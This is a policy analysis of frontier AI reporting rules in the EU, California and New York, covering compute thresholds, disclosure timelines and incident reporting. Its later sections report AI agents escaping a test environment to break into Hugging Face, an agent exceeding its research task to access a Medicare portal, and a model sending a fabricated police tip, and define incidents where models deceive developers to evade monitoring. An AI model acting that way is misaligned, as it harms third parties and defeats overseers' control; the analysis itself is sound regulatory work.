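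Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the leading developers use the more efficient training methods too, and spend the compute they save on building stronger models. The first model with a new dangerous ability therefore still tends to be very large. Its developer has to report, which gives the regulator some warning before models trained with less compute gain the same ability.

Requiring reports only from large developers at the frontier works well for catching a danger when it first appears, but poorly for tracking its spread. California's legislature more or less admitted this in its findings for SB 53, which accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

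Distillation speeds up the spread. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate answers produced by a large one, the teacher. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of what the 200-billion-parameter model in the example needed.

Whether a law covers the student depends on which compute counts toward the law's threshold. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate private synthetic data for the student, even data the developer later discards. Generating each token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter. If the 200-billion-parameter teacher generated all 20 trillion tokens, that would add 8 × 10^24 operations and bring the student's total to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If it generated a quarter of them,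 the total would be 4.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data.

This gap may not matter much when one company trains both models, because the regulator already knows about the teacher and the guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life. The guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The gap matters more when a rival trains a student on answers it bought through an API, because its regulator may know nothing about the student.

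### Compute at the point of use

A model can also become more capable without further training if its users let it reason for longer or run many copies on the same problem. GPT-6 Astra's first browser attack, for example, took it more than a day. Neither the EU nor the states count this computation towards their thresholds, and counting it would make little difference. A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 10 million tokens on one problem uses 4 × 10^18 operations, or one 25-millionth of the state threshold.

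This gap is less damaging than it looks, because training compute still picks out the models that can make good use of extra time. Extra time multiplies the ability a model gained in training, and a weak model left running for a week mostly makes more mistakes. The gap matters more for capability evaluations, which will understate the danger if testers give the model an hour and an attacker gives it a month.

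### Compute that nobody declares

Developers decide for themselves whether their models meet the reporting threshold. An outsider who suspects that a model exceeds it has to rely on chip purchases, electricity use and guesses about the model's size. Checking a developer's claim properly requires the access and tools described under verification below. A company that wants to avoid reporting can choose the lower of two defensible estimates without lying.

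EU rules block some of the easier ways to avoid reporting. Under the guidelines, a developer that trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and averages their weights must count 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the merged model. SB 53 does not mention merging, although "other material modifications" might cover it. If a developer fails to give the Commission a required notification, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer.

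SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered and whether developers can tell before training if they will be. Developers can estimate compute in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easier to check but has a separate drawback.

### Rich laboratories with little revenue

A laboratory may have billions of dollars from investors but no product and almost no revenue. It can easily afford a training run at the state threshold if the chips cost roughly $112 million. Because of its low revenue, the state laws would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to write a safety framework or publish its risk assessments.

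The test also uses the previous year's sales, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. It may release several models in the meantime.

Revenue has the advantage that accountants already measure it. Because affiliates' revenue counts too, a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory into a small subsidiary. The threshold also protects start-ups from costs they might not survive. That is a reason to spare companies with little money, but revenue is a poor measure of how much money a company has. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and spending on research and computing would be a better measure of a developer's resources than revenue is.

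New York's original RAISE Act did not have this gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original Act defined large developers by compute, and that the state switched to revenue when it brought the law closer to California's. Consistency between the states has some benefit for developers, but here it gave New York's law the same gap as California's.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

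These laws still apply to developers that publish their models' weights. The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. SB 53 defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, which plainly covers putting the weights online.

After a model is released, someone can download it and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This normally takes far less than a third of the original compute, so that person owes no report as the model's provider, even though they have made it more dangerous. The regulator can get only the original developer's assessment, which is useful only if it covers what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

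The rules also formally cover foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and companies outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. Crowell & Moring interpret the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

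There is some sign that the EU is using this reach. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's August requests for information had also gone to Chinese companies, though the Commission did not name them. But a developer with no staff, property or paying customers in a jurisdiction can ignore its regulators.

### Capability as the trigger

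If lawmakers are worried about dangerous capabilities, it seems natural to base reporting requirements on them. A law could cover any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, however little compute went into it. Developers could then no longer avoid reporting such a model by using efficient training or distillation.

When a reporting requirement depends on test results, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. Before release, usually only people who work for the developer can do this, and the developer has another reason not to test thoroughly because the results could bring the model under the law. This trigger also comes too late to give notice of a training run, because there is nothing to test until the run is well under way.

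The AI Act deals with the timing by classifying models provisionally by compute and finally by capability. But it measures capability against the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission's guidelines say that this level will change. Suppose a model in 2029 can do everything Astra could do in 2026, but the most advanced models are by then far more capable. Its developer could argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", although it would be no safer than Astra was. The Commission could still consider the model's reach and other criteria, but a fixed level of danger would be a better test for this purpose.

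The Commission also needs criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk. According to LexisNexis, the internal note that made the compute threshold a priority for 2026 ranked work on these criteria lower. The power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is the EU's main answer to efficient training, but it will be hard to use consistently until that work is done. The power is still worth having, because a regulator that learns from a whistleblower or outside tester that a small model is dangerous can act without waiting for a new statute.

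### The company as the trigger

The alternative is to regulate the developer rather than its individual models. A third Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for this on the grounds that rules based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date and are hard to update. American law already regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

A company-wide duty suits reporting well because much of what a regulator needs to know concerns the company as a whole, such as how well it protects its weights and what its staff use unreleased models for. It would also cover the small distilled models that a large developer releases alongside its flagship. Under SB 53 as it stands, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

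However, a company trigger needs its own threshold, which can cover too few companies or too many. A revenue threshold would miss a rich laboratory with no product, while a threshold based only on size would cover a large retailer that trains a modest model to answer customers' questions. A company trigger would also miss a small group that develops a dangerous capability at low cost, which is the case a capability trigger handles best.

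The state laws combine the two approaches by applying most duties only when the model exceeds the compute threshold and the company also exceeds the revenue threshold. Most duties therefore don't apply to a high-revenue company's model if it is efficient enough to stay under the compute threshold, or to an enormous model from a company without sales.

Requiring reports when either test is met would close more of these gaps. Planned compute could trigger notice of a training run, since no other measure is available that early. A company that had crossed the compute threshold once and spent heavily enough on AI could then have to report on all its capable models. The agency could also have the power to designate anything both tests missed. More companies would have to report, and the agency would have more reports to read.

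Earlier versions of California's SB 53 set a lower revenue threshold of $100 million, covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, and let the Attorney General adjust which developers were covered, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill's supporters dropped all three provisions to address opponents' concerns.

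## What developers must disclose, and when

A developer that meets these thresholds publishes some documents, sends others to an agency in confidence, and keeps the rest in case a regulator asks for them. Most of these duties begin late in a model's lifecycle.

Northgate, an invented company, has $2 billion in annual revenue, offices in New York and California, and customers in the EU. It already sells one frontier model. On 11 January 2027 it commits to training another with 3 × 10^26 operations. Training starts on 1 March, staff begin using the finished model on 5 July, and Northgate releases it to the public on 4 October. Northgate has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties.

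### Before and during training

Northgate should already be on New York's register by the time it plans the new model. The state's new AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Infobae reported that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers.

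*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (reproduced by Public.Law) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its owners, and three people whom officials can contact. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only name holders of 50% or more, and often there will be none. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and large developers share the cost of running the scheme.

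The statute doesn't require the statement to mention any particular model. The section gives DIGIT no power to refuse to register a company because its model is dangerous, although the ban on developing without a statement makes registration resemble a licence.

Registration could reveal a company's first frontier training run. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. If a rich company with no such model appears on New York's list, it has probably just started training one. Northgate is already on the list, so its new run won't show up there.

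The EU does learn about the model itself. Northgate plans to use 30 times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so it knows on 11 January that the model will cross the threshold. It must notify the European Commission by 25 January, 35 days before training starts. A less forthcoming company might claim that its plans were not yet firm, but it should still have estimated the compute by the time training starts, so it should notify by 15 March, two weeks into training.

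Under the AI Act, the notice need only include the information that shows the model meets the threshold, which is mostly the compute estimate. The Commission doesn't have to publish the notice, but it must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Under the Code of Practice, signatories also confirm a safety framework within four weeks of the notice and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. An established signatory will normally have done this for an earlier model.

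California and New York receive nothing about the run. Northgate has had a safety framework on its website since 2026 because California requires one. New York's version of the duty, in the State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover in detail. They include the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so a framework with weak thresholds could satisfy the disclosure duty if it described them fully.

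### Internal use

From 5 July, Northgate's engineers use the model to write code and run experiments. California and New York both require large developers to send, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use. Developers send California's summaries to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's to DIGIT. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out New York's requirement and lets a developer agree on another reasonable schedule with DIGIT.

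New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. Northgate's summary for July to September is therefore due on 30 October, 117 days after staff started using the model and 26 days after its public release. That is too late for an official to use the summary to question the release before it happens.

The word "any" weakens the duty further, because the section requires Northgate to summarise the assessments it has made but sets no minimum number. A company that never assessed the risks of internal use would probably be breaking its own framework, which must cover those risks. But within that framework, the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

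The summaries are confidential. New York limits access to authorised staff and exempts the summaries from its freedom of information law. The exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. The intention is clear enough, but someone who wants the summaries could use the error to challenge the exemption in court.

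None of the EU's routine filings falls due at this stage. The notice came months earlier, and the main report is due at release.

### Release

By 4 October Northgate has to publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contacting it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would be on a sales page anyway. The useful part applies only to large developers, which must add summaries of:

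- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps they took under their framework

Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York as identical, so Northgate can write one set for both states. It can also put the information in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. New York's text allows publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can comply by posting the report when it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to read it beforehand.

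Under the Code of Practice, the EU's AI Office gets a fuller account in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, how the company developed it, and how the company identified, analysed and reduced each systemic risk. The company must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. This gives officials reasoning they can test, which a list of evaluation scores may not.

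The Model Report is also due by release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, until 25 October in Northgate's case, if it sends an interim report straight away. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to read the report before release either. The Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

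The AI Act requires technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, compute and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluations and adversarial testing. Northgate must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data.

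### The year after release

Northgate sends each state four quarterly summaries between October 2027 and October 2028. If the model is still among its most capable on the market, the company updates the EU's Model Report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. It reviews its safety framework at least once a year. It renews its New York registration every two years, or sooner if the details change materially.

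A developer's published framework can be out of date, because New York allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. If Northgate loosened its framework on 1 May 2028 and released an upgraded model on 3 May, it could wait until 31 May to publish the new framework. For those four weeks after the release, outsiders would be comparing the upgrade with rules the company had already replaced.

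The upgrade needs its own transparency report only if it counts as "substantially modified". Northgate makes that judgement too, because it must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough.

Arranged roughly in the order of a model's life, the routine duties are:

| Document | Where | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | New York | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change | DIGIT, which publishes a list of filers |
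| Notice that a model will exceed 10^25 operations | EU | Within two weeks of knowing | The Commission, which publishes a list of models |
| Safety framework | California and New York; Illinois from January 2028 | Must already be in place; reviewed yearly in California and New York | The public, with redactions |
| Safety framework under the Code | EU signatories | Within four weeks of the notice, then five business days to send it | The AI Office, unredacted |
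| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | California and New York | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | State agencies, in confidence |
| Transparency report | California and New York; Illinois from January 2027 | By release | The public, with redactions |
| Model Report under the Code | EU signatories | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
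| Technical documentation | EU | Ready at release and kept up to date | The AI Office, on request |
| Training-data summary | EU | By release | The public |

### Notice of a training run

The EU notice is the only one of these documents that gives a government information about a particular model before or during its training. The states' quarterly summaries can cover a model between training and release. Developers provide the other documents about a specific model at release or on request.

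For a little over a year, the US federal government tried to learn about training runs in advance. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop powerful models with potential military or other dangerous uses. According to Kolt and colleagues, the reports would cover training activities, possession of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

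The order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel developers to report. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Companies would have had to tell the bureau each quarter whether they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. They would also have had to report any very large computing clusters they had.

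The bureau would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, security, control of the weights and red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company would normally have reported a run planned six months ahead in a quarterly notice before the run started. But if a company planned and began a run within the same quarter, as Northgate did, the run could have been under way before the bureau learned of it.

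The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No state law has replaced it.

The loss of early notice mainly reduced agencies' time to prepare, since such a notice would rarely have justified stopping a training run. An agency that knew in January about a release expected in October could have reserved testers, asked how the company would protect the weights, and arranged access to checkpoints. At present, a state agency may not learn of the model until the day the public does.

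New York could restore some of this without a new statute. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The examples are information after incidents, plans and protocols, and safety frameworks sent to the office. The list does not include notice of a planned training run, but it is expressly open-ended. A developer could argue, with some force, that the legislature deliberately tied disclosures about individual models to their release.

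### What Kolt and colleagues would add

Kolt and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for what developers should report. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so developers' concerns about confidentiality were represented. Under the proposal, developers would share details of development only with government, and information on risks and safeguards more widely.

The details for government include how the developer filtered its data and where customers are using the model. For cybersecurity, officials would also get a list of the training hardware, the cloud providers, the data centre locations, and known weaknesses in the software used to build the model. For biology, they would learn which biological data went into training and whether the developer had tried to improve particular skills in the model, such as predicting how a pathogen interacts with its host.

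Other participating developers, and independent experts with good information security, would also see the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and reports of incidents, including near misses. They would learn about safeguards, staff screening, and cases where the company's procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture and training methods, so a company could warn its rivals about a danger without revealing how to build its model.

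The boundary is hard to draw, as the paper acknowledges. A new alignment technique may make a model both safer and more useful, so it belongs in both categories. Under the biology appendix, for example, the inventory of biological training data goes only to government, while test results on a model's ability to explain how to make a pandemic pathogen also go to experts and rival developers, even though the test results may well be more dangerous. The proposal lets developers send such findings to only some government bodies, and the same caution would make sense for experts and rival developers.

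A company may also avoid running tests because a plaintiff could use bad results in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from their participation, alongside sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. Reports to rivals could be anonymous, although the tests a company ran may reveal its identity.

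Current law follows this scheme only in part. The EU's technical documentation resembles the government-only category, but developers provide it only when the AI Office asks. The state laws require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not to give details of how they trained the model. The paper leaves open whether developers should report a fixed number of days before deployment or when a model reaches some level of capability. A fixed period before release would be simple to write into law and would fix the worst defect in the current laws.

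### Public or confidential

Companies have two good reasons to keep some disclosures from the public. Rivals could copy training methods that were expensive to develop. Some safety information is also dangerous to publish, because attackers could learn what to try from a precise account of how testers got past a model's refusals. A developer that can report confidentially may therefore report more.

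Confidential reports have few readers, so if DIGIT's staff miss an error in a quarterly summary, no academic or competitor will find it. Public documents made it possible to compare OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra with those of the UK's AI Security Institute. People outside the agency can also notice when a public report is missing, but only the agency will know that a confidential one is late.

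The New York State Senate text lets a developer redact its disclosures when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and the section does not require it to send the full version to anyone. Northgate could remove the name of a test that its model had failed, cite public safety, and keep the original on file. Neither the public nor DIGIT could tell from the published page whether the redaction was proper, so any real check would have to come later, probably in an investigation.

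As a result, the state starts with no more information about a published framework than the public has. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the public gets summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU's arrangement is better for checking redactions but depends more heavily on the AI Office's competence.

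The obvious improvement is to give the regulator a full copy of each developer's framework and the public a redacted one, and to let the regulator reject redactions it finds unjustified. New York could do part of this, because DIGIT can make a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review them.

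Confidential information can also reach more readers without becoming public. The New York State Senate text allows DIGIT to send internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and those copies stay exempt from disclosure. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. More agencies could then look for problems, but the information might also leak from any new recipient.

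### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

No one has measured how much public disclosure increases the care that frontier AI developers take. For years, the best-known measurement of this effect in any industry came from restaurant kitchens.

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that displayed a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants, but few diners saw the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used the change to study what happens when customers can see the quality of what they buy. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so the economists could compare restaurants within the county as well as with those in the rest of California.

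Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of the state. Some of that fall could have come from diners moving to cleaner restaurants, but the researchers calculated that this could not explain all of it and concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner. Disclosure through a card in the window therefore looked like a cheap and powerful form of regulation.

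The hospital result depended on the assumption that, without the cards, admissions in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as those elsewhere in California. Suppose, with invented figures, that admissions in Los Angeles fell from 125 to 100 while those in a comparison area of the same size stayed at 100. The estimated effect of the cards would be a 20% reduction. But if an outbreak had temporarily raised Los Angeles admissions from their usual 100 to 125, they would have returned to 100 without the cards, and the true effect of the cards would be zero.

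Something like this seems to have happened. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards.

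They then ran a placebo test, checking for an effect where there should be none. They found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading. The 20% reduction disappeared with better data and methods.

The reanalysis removes the evidence that the cards kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't prove that they did nothing. The increase in scores can't replace that evidence, because scores can rise either when kitchens are cleaner or when an inspector hesitates to give an 89 because one more point means an A. Ho's earlier study of restaurant grading, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A.

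### From kitchens to AI developers

The restaurant cards had most of the features that should make disclosure work. An independent inspector gave the score, and diners could understand it at a glance. They also bore the risk themselves and could eat elsewhere. Transparency reports lack these features. Developers write them, often at great length, and the people most at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. Customers who read the reports may be happy with a model that endangers strangers. If the evidence for the cards is this weak, lawmakers should not assume that publication alone will make developers much safer.

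In some ways, though, frontier AI developers are easier to scrutinise than Los Angeles restaurants were. There are only a few of them, rather than thousands, and journalists, researchers and rivals read their documents closely. A bad result can embarrass a developer even if no ordinary customer opens the report, and this scrutiny probably does change some behaviour.

The warning about measurement transfers best to frontier AI. Once disclosure laws are in force, developers will probably publish longer frameworks and report more evaluations, much as restaurant hygiene scores rose in Los Angeles. These increases would not prove that models are safer, though officials may be tempted to treat them as proof. Better evidence would come from outcomes that developers do not produce themselves, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards before and after a law takes effect.

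Even then, the comparison would be difficult. Ho and his co-authors could compare Los Angeles with neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. But the state AI laws all cover the same few frontier developers, which generally release the same models everywhere, so researchers will have no unaffected group for comparison.

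## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Developers submit routine filings on a schedule or when they launch a product. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the next quarterly summary may be months away. The law therefore also requires developers to report certain incidents within a fixed time, and it protects some employees who tell the authorities what their employer has left out.

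### What counts as an incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

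Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt. That is hard to defend, because a warning is most useful after the weights are stolen but before anyone uses them. The category for catastrophes is not much help either, because the state would already know about a disaster that had killed more than 50 people, although a report might identify the model responsible.

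The Illinois list is similar, judging by the summary on Mondaq, and Morrison Foerster note that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

California's legislature had already passed a wider definition of a reportable incident in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These events included the theft or escape of a model's weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

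The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident also requires a bad outcome, but the threshold is lower. A single death qualifies, as does serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

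Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys a retailer's records, costing the retailer $200 million but injuring nobody. The loss is below California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and the state's loss-of-control category applies only if someone is injured. Under the EU's rules, the incident would probably count as serious harm to property.

### When the clock starts

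| Regime and event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois, critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
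| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger (California and New York) |
| EU Code, disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

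Under the Code, a developer that reasonably suspects its model caused the incident must report it without waiting for proof. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an agent at Northgate, the invented developer, escapes the company's control and sends a factory commands that injure a worker. On 21 March an engineer notices odd entries in the logs. By 31 March her team has good reason to believe that the agent was responsible, and on 20 April the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

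New York's deadline is 3 April. If Northgate "discovers" the incident under California law only when the lawyers reach their conclusion, California's deadline is 5 May, 32 days later. California's longer reporting period accounts for 12 of those days, and its later start accounts for the other 20. California could argue that Northgate discovered the incident on 31 March, which would make the deadline 15 April, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

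None of these deadlines starts running until the developer learns of the event. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that nobody at the company noticed for 72 days. It also reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. A 72-hour deadline achieves little after delays this long. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents but lets them choose the method.

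California's 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury, so the event must already be a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of an agent that is about to hurt someone for the first time, the developer may have no duty to warn anyone unless the agent has also deceived its developer. Any sensible company would call the authorities anyway, but the law should require it to.

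### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. AFP reported in August that nearly 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* and Financial Express between them supply the order of events:

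- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **By 21 July:** OpenAI informed the European Commission.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore went public about a day after identifying its agents, which would have met the deadline in every regime in the table, including those not yet in force. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so in the state's view OpenAI had no duty to report it and missed no deadline there (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

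This is plainly right for three of the four categories. Nobody was injured, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. The deception category is more arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test designed to make a model deceive its own developer. But breaking out of an environment isn't necessarily deceptive, and California would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, though a bolder agency might have argued that the deception category applied.

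No report of the breach to California's Office of Emergency Services is publicly known, but one could have been filed without becoming public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The office must publish anonymised totals from January 2027. It must also accept reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have sent one itself, but the office is required to review only reports from developers.

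The legal position is also unclear in the EU. The attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which would have to be reported within five days. But Financial Express described the briefing as voluntary, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents. It proposed defining these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring an injury, but not an agent that subverts only its developer's own systems. Such an agent may be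 more worrying, since it could interfere with the monitoring meant to catch the next incident.

According to Pho, Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower law. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The state's attorney general has since subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a claim of public nuisance and unfair competition and doesn't mention a missed report.

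### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to report a smaller breach in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The Guardian reported that it also accessed three other systems, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on the incident-tracking blog Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

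OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The notice went to a low-level public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

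OpenAI learned of the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. If the breach had been reportable under the rules in the table, this notice would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the Code's five-day deadline. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the breach on or after 26 August.

But the breach does not appear to meet California's definition either. It caused no known injury or large loss, and the public accounts describe an agent that went beyond its research task, without suggesting that it deceived OpenAI. No filing in California is known. Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, the report would have gone to an office in California. The state laws don't require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into, even though that organisation may need the warning most.

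Australia had no suitable reporting duty of its own. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and had said they would welcome a law requiring it. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current law and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

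The two cases suggest that voluntary disclosure is less reliable when an incident is still secret. OpenAI promptly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, where the victim had already announced the attack and people were looking for the culprit. It was slow to disclose the Medicare incident, which the victim apparently knew nothing about. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since the Medicare breach was far smaller and the company was dealing with several incidents at once. Even so, a legal duty to report matters most for incidents that outsiders don't know about.

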